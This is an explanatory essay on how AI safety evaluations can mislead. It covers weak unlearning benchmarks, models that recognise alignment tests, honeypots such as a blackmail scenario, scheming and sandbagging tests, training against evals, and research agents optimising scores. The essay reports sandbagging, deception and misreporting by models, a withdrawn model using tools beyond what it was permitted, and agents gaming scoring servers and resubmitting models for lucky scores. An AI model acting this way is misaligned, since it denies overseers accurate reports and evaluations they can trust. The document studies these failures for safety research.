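Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, looked for failures that appear without any attack. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that they surveyed, 82 percent used one set of questions the model should fail and another it should still answer. A method can do well on these tests by recognising which set a question belongs to.

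To test this, they took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's unlearning data, leaving the right answer in place. The original Zephyr generally did slightly better on the altered questions, while the RMU version dropped about 28 points, to nearly chance. RMU had apparently made the model fail whenever certain vocabulary appeared, much like the lexical overfitting that causes needless refusals.

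The MMLU average can also hide damage to neighbouring subjects. RMU lowered Zephyr's average by one point, but virology fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent and computer security from 65 to 45, according to scores from the WMDP team that Thaker and colleagues reproduce. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if each counted equally, the drop in virology would lower the average by less than half a point.

Another method, ECO, trained a classifier to recognise hazardous questions and then corrupted the model's input for those questions. The classifier was perfect on WMDP and MMLU because of an accident of formatting. The evaluation software puts the subject at the top of every question, and the MMLU subjects usually contained the word "college", while the WMDP ones did not. When Thaker and colleagues removed that line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37 percent, worse than random. (They examined the first version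 of the ECO paper.)

Thaker and colleagues also built a baseline without unlearning, a filter trained on half of the test questions. On the other half, the filter lowered biology accuracy to 31.7 percent, almost the same as RMU, with MMLU accuracy at 54.1 percent. It did worse than RMU on cybersecurity, at 39.8 percent. They note that filters can be useful safeguards in practice. But because a filter can nearly match RMU on biology without changing the model's weights, a low biology score is not evidence that a method changed what the weights contain.

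The benchmark's creators had warned that "benchmarking on only WMDP may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues found four papers that benchmarked only on WMDP.

### Recovery tests in 2026

Some researchers now try to recover the unlearned knowledge as part of their evaluations. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on WMDP's biology questions, and none withstood a thorough recovery attempt, though only some of them were claimed to be robust. The attacker also trained on other WMDP questions, some of which rely on the same information as the held-out ones, so part of the recovered accuracy may be new learning. Deeb and Roger had removed such overlaps from their version of WMDP.

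In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), methods that looked best before a recovery attempt tended to regain the most accuracy after it. RMU on Zephyr started near chance and regained 27.8 percentage points. This is partly because a method that barely lowers accuracy leaves little to regain. If one method lowers accuracy from 64 to 30 percent and it recovers to 58, while another lowers it from 64 to 60 and it stays there, the first has the larger recovery but the lower final score. Methods are therefore better compared by accuracy after the attempt than by the size of the rebound. A rebound also doesn't always mean that knowledge has returned, since in one case the extra training had partly repaired a model that unlearning had broken.

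*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a method that better resists attempts to recover unlearned knowledge. The paper's score is 1 minus accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, so higher is better. With a standard method on Zephyr, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.37 after a recovery attempt. Accuracy therefore rose to 63 percent, about what Li and colleagues measured before any unlearning. With the new method added, the score after the attempt was still 0.64, or 36 percent accuracy. But the attempt used only 60 training samples, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform against a better-equipped attacker.

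*UnlearningSoup* (2026) still uses the older measure, question accuracy, to evaluate its results on WMDP, and combines the biology and cybersecurity scores into a root mean square. By this measure the best possible value is 0, but a model could only avoid every correct answer by knowing which answers are correct. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that methods that alter weights generally assume a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to reveal any remaining knowledge. A survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), calls current solutions immature and asks for clear evaluation standards.

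### Leaving the knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues, based mainly at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to stop models from learning hazardous knowledge in the first place. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to restore some flagged documents in the last stage of training. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the computation, and the filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

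The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on harmful text. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple-choice questions, so it would have ranked first by the usual milestone, although it was less durable. When the team scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options, the filtered models performed at chance. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the earlier safeguards could withstand.

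A failed experiment in the same work raises further doubts about that score. The team added deliberately false biology texts to the training data, expecting scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. False texts should not teach correct answers, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that they instead made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit hints in the questions.

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that supplied the information and also retrained the model. Filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot repair an existing model. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Their models were small, had no chat training, and were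 well behind the best open models of their size.

They also concede that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. They expect good training data to be the attacker's main obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Their own attack used documents from WMDP, the same documents from which they had taken the filter's list of terms. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep out hazardous knowledge as WMDP defines it, but other hazardous knowledge would need a separate test.

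### When suppression is enough

Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for models that a company runs on its own servers. They explicitly excluded later retraining from the threats they addressed, because users of such a model see only its output and the company can apply unlearning as the last step before release. They also proposed giving approved researchers access to the original model. Deeb and Roger agree that safety doesn't strictly require removing information, since making it hard enough to reach could suffice. They prefer removal because developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks.

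A developer could therefore adopt the narrower target of keeping a hosted model from giving hazardous details to ordinary users who ask for them. *ICCU* describes WMDP roughly this way, as a test of whether a model can be prevented from disclosing dangerous information. A low score is more relevant to this target, but multiple-choice questions are still a poor imitation of real use. Thaker and colleagues cite a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books. It had been trained to fail at completing sentences about them, yet it answered multiple-choice questions correctly. A fair test of the narrower target would include open-ended requests, known jailbreaks, and harmless questions that happen to use hazardous vocabulary.

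Suppose 1,000 people ask a hosted model for hazardous details, and 990 give up when the answers are useless. Suppression has then stopped nearly all the casual misuse, and the company can watch for the ten who persist. If the company publishes the weights instead, any of those ten who restores the knowledge can share that copy with the other 990, and the company cannot recall it.

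## Alignment test scores when models recognise or are trained on the tests

Alignment tests measure whether a model causes harm on its own initiative, such as by lying about its work or sabotaging a rival system, whereas refusal and unlearning scores measure how it responds to harmful requests. Testers can't wait for real cases, so they stage them in scenarios called honeypots. In one that Anthropic published in 2025, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The testers count how often the model blackmails him.

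A low rate of misbehaviour in honeypots can be misleading for two reasons. The model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Or the developer may have trained it on similar scenarios, which can improve its behaviour in those scenarios but change little elsewhere.

### How recognition changes a score

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the runs it takes to be real and in 1 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share a of the runs, the measured rate is

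rate = a × 1% + (1 − a) × 10%.

If the model recognises 60 percent of the test runs (a = 0.6), the measured misbehaviour rate is 4.6 percent. If a later version recognises 95 percent of the runs and is otherwise the same, the measured rate drops to 1.45 percent. The developer would report that misbehaviour had fallen by about two thirds, but the rate in situations the model takes to be real would still be 10 percent.

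Models sometimes remark in their chain of thought that a scenario looks like a test. Comparing runs with and without such remarks is not enough to show that recognition improves behaviour, because the scenarios may differ too. Suppose half the scenarios are crude and half are subtle. The model recognises 80 percent of the crude ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones. It misbehaves in 2 percent of the crude ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones, whether or not it recognises them. Over all the runs, it misbehaves in 3.6 percent of those it recognises and 8.4 percent of the others, although recognition has no effect. To measure the effect of recognition, an experimenter has to vary whether the model recognises the test while keeping the scenario the same.

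### Tests for scheming

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, worked on this problem with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The study tested how well deliberative alignment reduces scheming, which means secretly pursuing misaligned goals. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts.

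The tests give a model a chance to mislead the people it works for. In one, it records measurements that exceed a limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. In another, it gets an impossible programming task and can submit work and falsely claim it is complete. A third checks for sandbagging by letting the model learn that a high score on some questions will have an undesirable consequence, such as losing its abilities and not being deployed. In a fourth, the model answers a survey in private and then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse it upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking.

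The study found that OpenAI's model o3 occasionally wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and that this recognition affected how often it misbehaved. A later post by two OpenAI researchers, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026), reported that the share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked on being in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and contained no alignment scenarios. It took place before any safety training, so the anti-scheming training did not cause the rise.

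Schoen and Nitishinskaya also studied a broader behaviour they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor the model's actions. Remarks about alignment tests never appeared in capability tests, but metagaming increased in both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, since in the log test, for example, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The researchers suggest that thinking about the grader helps models get high rewards, in which case ordinary capability training could keep producing it.

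Metagaming did not reliably make o3 behave better. In the survey test, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight during the run but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. A model can also recognise a test but misread its purpose. If it concludes that the graders want it to follow every instruction, it may carry out a dangerous one. The formula above assumes that recognition always lowers the rate of misbehaviour, which is the usual concern but is not always true.

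The safety training that followed had mixed effects. In the log test, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 percent at the end of the capability run to 0.7 percent in the released o3, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. In the sandbagging test, misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent and metagaming from 23.5 to 54.5 percent. In the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent.

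Schoen and Nitishinskaya offer two explanations for the apparent success in the log result. The model may have learned to act honestly for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. They were still working on a way to tell these apart. The thoughts that do get written down are also hard to count, because o3 increasingly referred to its imagined overseers by odd terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard". The researchers found these terms only after extensive reading.

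### Suppressing the recognition

As part of the assessment in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Lindsey's team ran an experiment that suppressed the model's internal recognition of tests. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the team steered the model with SAE latents related to evaluations and with directions found by contrasting pairs of sentences, in which one sentence called the scenario real and the other called it fictional.

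According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model's internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read the emails in a blackmail test. When these representations were suppressed, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain part of the model's good scores, but probably not all of them, because some suppression methods led to no blackmail.

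A latent that responds to discussions of AI safety may help a model both spot tests and behave well in real use. Suppressing the latent would then raise misbehaviour even if the model had never suspected a test. Steering in random directions of the same strength can show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect, but it can't separate two functions of one latent. The increase in misbehaviour is therefore good evidence that the original score was fragile, but weaker evidence about how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real.

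Apollo, which also tested Sonnet 4.5, said it could not rule out that the low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic tested its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on many similar variants of three honeypot scenarios, in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 often remarked that these were tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them in many runs where it said nothing. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind, and declined to publish them in full.

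Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's outputs included remarks about being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models. The model's internal representations also appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, so counting written remarks would understate how much it recognises tests. Anthropic says this recognition has had modest effects on behaviour so far.

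### Training on scenarios like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from blackmailing people. The researchers measured success by the average misbehaviour rate in three honeypots, tests that give an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The three tests were about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The researchers began by "training against the eval". They had a model write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that did not take the unethical option.

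| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, responses with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

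The second row is surprising because every response in that training data showed an assistant turning down a very similar temptation. For the next two rows, the team generated better responses by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to defer to human judgement or be open about uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. In the resulting responses, the assistant discussed why the harmful option was wrong, whereas in the earlier ones it had often just ignored that option.

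Training on test-like scenarios therefore improved the measure the team had targeted, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out metrics from automated audits, in which a model looks for many kinds of bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. In terms of causal Goodhart, the honeypot rate was a symptom of a broader fault, and the training improved the rate without correcting much of the fault.

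The advice data in the last row is very different from the tests. A user describes a dilemma, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and the assistant gives a careful answer. The assistant is not in danger and takes no action itself. Training on this data matched the best honeypot score with about 1/28 as many tokens, and the resulting model did better on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment.

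In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the values and character the company wants Claude to have. The misbehaviour rate was 1 percent with this step and 19 percent when the team skipped it. The topics were equally far from the honeypots in both versions, so the gain seems to have come mainly from the quality of the answers. The distance from the tests makes it more believable that the gain is general.

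The team also used the honeypot scores to choose between many versions of the training data, so the honeypots were not strictly a held-out test, even for the advice data. Regressional Goodhart is unlikely to explain a drop from 22 to 1 percent, but chance could easily determine which of two datasets scoring around 1 or 2 percent ranks higher. The broader assessment is better evidence for comparing such datasets.

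Only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were trained on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models, which did not have this training. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also made frequent remarks about testing, which led Anthropic to distrust its test results. Training on honeypots may partly explain these remarks, by teaching the models to recognise honeypots, but o3 became more aware of alignment tests without any such training.

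A check designed for one of these problems can miss the other. If a model has learned a narrow rule against blackmailing people whose affairs it discovers in emails, it will follow the rule even when researchers suppress its recognition of tests, so they will find nothing wrong. If a model recognises tests in general, it may behave well in a new scenario that is as obviously staged as the old ones. To rule out both explanations for good behaviour, a developer has to vary the scenario and the model's recognition of tests.

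### Gains that carry over

There is fairly strong evidence that alignment training can generalise. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large, well-constructed set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Just adding descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training also improved honeypot scores by a small but significant amount, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks. The models were pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have seen the published version during pretraining.

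OpenAI researchers found a similar effect when they added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being to their usual reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, which covered areas such as deception, reward hacking, flattery and health advice. If the training had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, about 26 would have improved. Training on health conversations alone improved the scores for reward hacking and deception, which is hard to explain as practice on the test. However, the count doesn't show how large the gains were, and related benchmarks may rise together.

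A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would outside the test, just as people who notice they are being watched often do what they would have done anyway. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a commentary on the model's system card, Zvi points out that some of the tests contained nothing to show that they were tests, since the model could easily meet an identical situation in real use. Its behaviour improved on those tests too, so he doubts that evaluation awareness was the main cause of its better safety results, though he thinks it had at least some effect in many places.

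Metagaming has been observed in real use, but very rarely. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal conversations with its coding tool and about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of where the model was actually running. These figures count only reasoning that the model wrote down and a monitor flagged, so they are closer to a lower limit than an estimate.

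The most useful comparison is between a model's test results and its behaviour after release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, which is evidence of a link between test scores and safety that honeypot scores alone can't provide. But OpenAI also added closer monitoring and gave users more control before it restored access, so the new tests may not explain all of the improvement.

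Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that tests built from real incidents include only the incidents somebody caught. If developers repeatedly train or select models to avoid those, they also favour models that misbehave only when nobody is monitoring them. Such a model would do better and better on the incident tests, and its record in production would also appear to improve. Anthropic's researchers have kept looking for failures that have not happened yet. Even after substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, they found further concerning behaviour by inventing and simulating new settings in which an agent's failure could do harm.

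### Keeping the written reasoning out of the reward

All these checks depend partly on the reasoning that models write before they act. Training a model against a monitor that reads this reasoning can teach the model to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Developers who want to keep the reasoning as evidence therefore have to leave it out of the training reward.

In September 2026, OpenAI adopted a guideline that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The graders can still judge what the model did. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

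A company can accidentally break the rule against grading a model's reasoning during training. OpenAI discovered that graders in some of the training for its recent models had also been scoring the models' reasoning. It published an analysis arguing that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The episode suggests that a short period of such grading does not necessarily make a model's reasoning useless for monitoring, and that developers have to check their training systems to know whether they have followed the rule.

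Developers can still end up optimising for a signal that they leave out of the reward. The same guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which this blocks further progress. A team under pressure to meet such a threshold will try changes until the measured awareness drops. If the measure counts written remarks about being tested, a model that recognises tests without saying so will pass. Using the measure to choose between a handful of training runs distorts it far less than using it in every step of training, but still favours runs in which it happens to be low.

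### A release that the tests stopped

Alignment tests can still reveal problems that lead a developer to withhold a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model would sometimes try to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

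A bad result like this is usually more informative than a good one. A model that recognises a test has a reason to hide deception but seldom a reason to fake it, so recognition could more easily lower the measured rate than raise it. The exception is a model that misreads what the graders want, as o3 sometimes did. The tests could evidently still detect that one version was worse than the last, but they can't establish that GPT-6 Astra, the version OpenAI did release, has no hidden faults of the same kind.

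The decision is also a fairly easy case for OpenAI's safety process. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers dislike an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for the decision. A harder case would be a model that customers liked and that failed only a staged test of sabotage.

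OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and build later versions of GPT-6 from it. The tests will have been useful if they lead the company to find and repair the cause of the deception. But if it simply tries again until a version passes, it is using the tests to select that version. Suppose a version that is no better has a 20 percent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of five such versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Testing the successful version on scenarios not used to choose it would often reveal whether it had passed by luck.

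OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that, as of November 2026, the company requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo place a team of six inside the company for four months. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says the team will assess four claims: that training did not reward subverting human oversight, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Only the second claim rests mainly on staged tests, so a model that behaved well just because it recognised them could still fail the assessment on the other three. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, including evidence for its conclusions,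 but may not request removals because a finding is unfavourable.

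## AI agents that optimise alignment research scores

An AI agent given a numeric score to raise can propose a training method, write the code, run the experiment, read the result and start again. It can make hundreds of attempts, whereas a company that retrains a model until some version passes its tests might make five. This speeds up the hill-climbing that research communities already do. It also adds a risk that a model that learned to exploit graders during its own training will do the same to a research score.

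### Luck in ten attempts and in ten thousand

Testing more methods inflates the best score even if every agent is honest. Suppose agents test their methods on 500 questions, and every method has a true accuracy of 70 percent. The standard error of a measured accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of 100 methods will score about 75 percent on average.

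| Methods tried | Expected luck of the best, in standard errors | Its apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 77.9% |

The amount that luck adds to the best score grows slowly with the number of attempts. Going from 10 attempts to 10,000 raises it by less than 5 points. With 10,000 attempts, a test of about 3,100 questions would bring it back to 3 points. Testing the winning method once on 500 new questions would give an average score of 70 percent, its true accuracy, however many methods the agents had tried.

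In practice the errors are correlated, because methods that start from the same model and are tested on the same questions make many of the same mistakes. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the winner's lead over the average method, to about 4 points after 10,000 attempts.

An agent that can submit answers and see its score can find the correct answers much faster than by guessing at random. On a yes-or-no test with 500 questions, it can change one answer at a time and check whether the score rises. After about 500 submissions it would know every answer, and it could then get a perfect score without having a method for solving the questions.

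### Weak teachers and strong students

Anthropic researchers gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. It is a small-scale version of people overseeing systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

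where each term is accuracy on a test and the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels.

The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, more than twice what the two researchers could have worked in seven days without stopping.

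The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they also used the test set to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score highest and used it to train the next generation. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time, starting with the five examples they were least sure of.

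On maths and coding tasks, the agents found ways to avoid solving the problem they were set. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others ran programs against tests instead of predicting whether the code was correct. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says in its summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that it detected and disqualified such entries.

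PGR also magnifies lucky gains, because it divides by the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling. If the teacher scored 60 percent and the ceiling were 80, a lucky gain of 8 points would add 0.4 to PGR. Luck of that size could not explain the whole rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but because of it, results on other data are more informative than the 0.97.

Wen and colleagues applied two methods that agents had found on the chat data to maths and coding, changing only their settings. The best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still double the human result. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding, where it relied on the student's poor untrained guesses.

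A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say the trial used a different method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat, and they report no production trial of the method that reached 0.97. They suspect they extracted the model's preferences too crudely for the tested method to work, and they say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

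### Ten failures with public tests

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used a score that was harder to game. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on repairing ten kinds of failure in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

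The score measures how much of the gap to perfection a method closes, so raising a model's honesty from 40 to 70 percent closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, so the result is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The agents submitted trained models without seeing the test questions or knowing which benchmark the researchers had held out.

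| Failure | Behaviour to remove | Gap closed | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% | Points against ethics in text adventures |
| Deception | Stating known falsehoods under pressure | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | Tasks with software tools |
| Jailbreaks | Answering disguised harmful requests | 67% | An unseen kind of disguise |
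| Social bias | Letting demographic group shape content | 60% | New scenes and occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% | Cases under European data law |
| Power seeking | Harmful acts for gratuitous advantage | 41% | Unseen games |
| Hallucination | Claims a source does not support | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | Confident answers without knowledge | 39% | Science questions |
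| Sycophancy | Giving way to the user's beliefs | 26% | False premises and repeated pushback |

The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out tests. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods. The chosen methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better on almost every failure in Petri, the automated conversational tester from AuditBench. The Petri result is the cleanest evidence in the study because nobody had used Petri scores to select methods.

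When a team of agents optimised for a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4 percent on the held-out test benchmark. On two other benchmarks, the method widened the gap by 11.9 percent and closed only 2.0 percent of it, respectively. Testing on the held-out benchmark alone would therefore have missed these failures.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether behaviour kept improving as scores improved. For two failures, they ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri scores range from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

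| Model | Prompt injection | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Method near the bottom | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Method near the middle | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Winning method | 2.1 | 5.7 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. The benchmarks may not have allowed higher scores, or the small models may have been close to the best they could do. Some of the winners' lead over the middle of the ranking was probably also due to luck. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to show whether the gains stop or just slow down.

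### Costs that the checks missed or caught

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of this study, says the fixes did not degrade capabilities. But scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for all ten winning methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The capability check rejected a method only when its confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Each decline was within the margin of error, but ten declines out of ten are hard to attribute to chance. In the blog version, Chen and colleagues say more cautiously that the methods "largely" preserved capability.

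The check on over-refusal worked better. In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week repairing ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best submission to pass every check scored 21.61 out of 100, while a rejected one scored 48.02. Every submission with a score between those two failed because the model refused too many harmless requests. Without this check, the agents would have reported more than twice the progress, much of it gained through refusals.

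Petri produced the score in that experiment, so it could no longer serve as an independent check. The same applies to the study's most striking result, in which Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. But the agent targeted the ten failures included in the score, while production training also has to address many others.

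A monitor that read the records of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. One resubmission reached a top three by luck, but no cheating method won. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

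### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on every failure, after 6.4 hours on average.

The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Anthropic's chart for deception also favours the agents, because it compares the average of their best methods across several runs (85 percent) with the average of all the human ideas (20 percent). The agents led the best human idea by only 20 percent.

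In the same study, thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. On these benchmarks, at least, a human's starting idea helped little once agents could iterate. People still chose the failures and benchmarks and checked the labels.

### Research questions without a score

Agents did much worse when they had no score to optimise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting changes in tabular data. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

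The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was poor. They dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests, and one concluded from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments, and both gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. They left more than half of the model budget unspent.

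Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents abandoned attractive claims in favour of negative results. A reliable automated reviewer could in principle supply the missing score. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Getting a paper accepted at a leading conference is also much harder than improving on an untrained model. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, which makes it less likely that one model or its software caused the failures.

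### Which problems get solved

Automated research already looks useful for failures that have several good tests and data the agents cannot access. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Wen and colleagues argue that giving agents the well-specified problems would free people to work on vaguer ones.

That benefit depends on people moving to the vaguer problems. A laboratory could instead fund the work that produces rising scores. The range of problems chosen is already narrow. Chen and colleagues chose failures that had public benchmarks, and say that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Anthropic likewise says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because it suits automation unusually well.

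*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact and reports that agents given a metric for an alignment task often misunderstood the spirit of the task. The logs contained hundreds of jargon-heavy code changes, and people who read them often formed wrong impressions.

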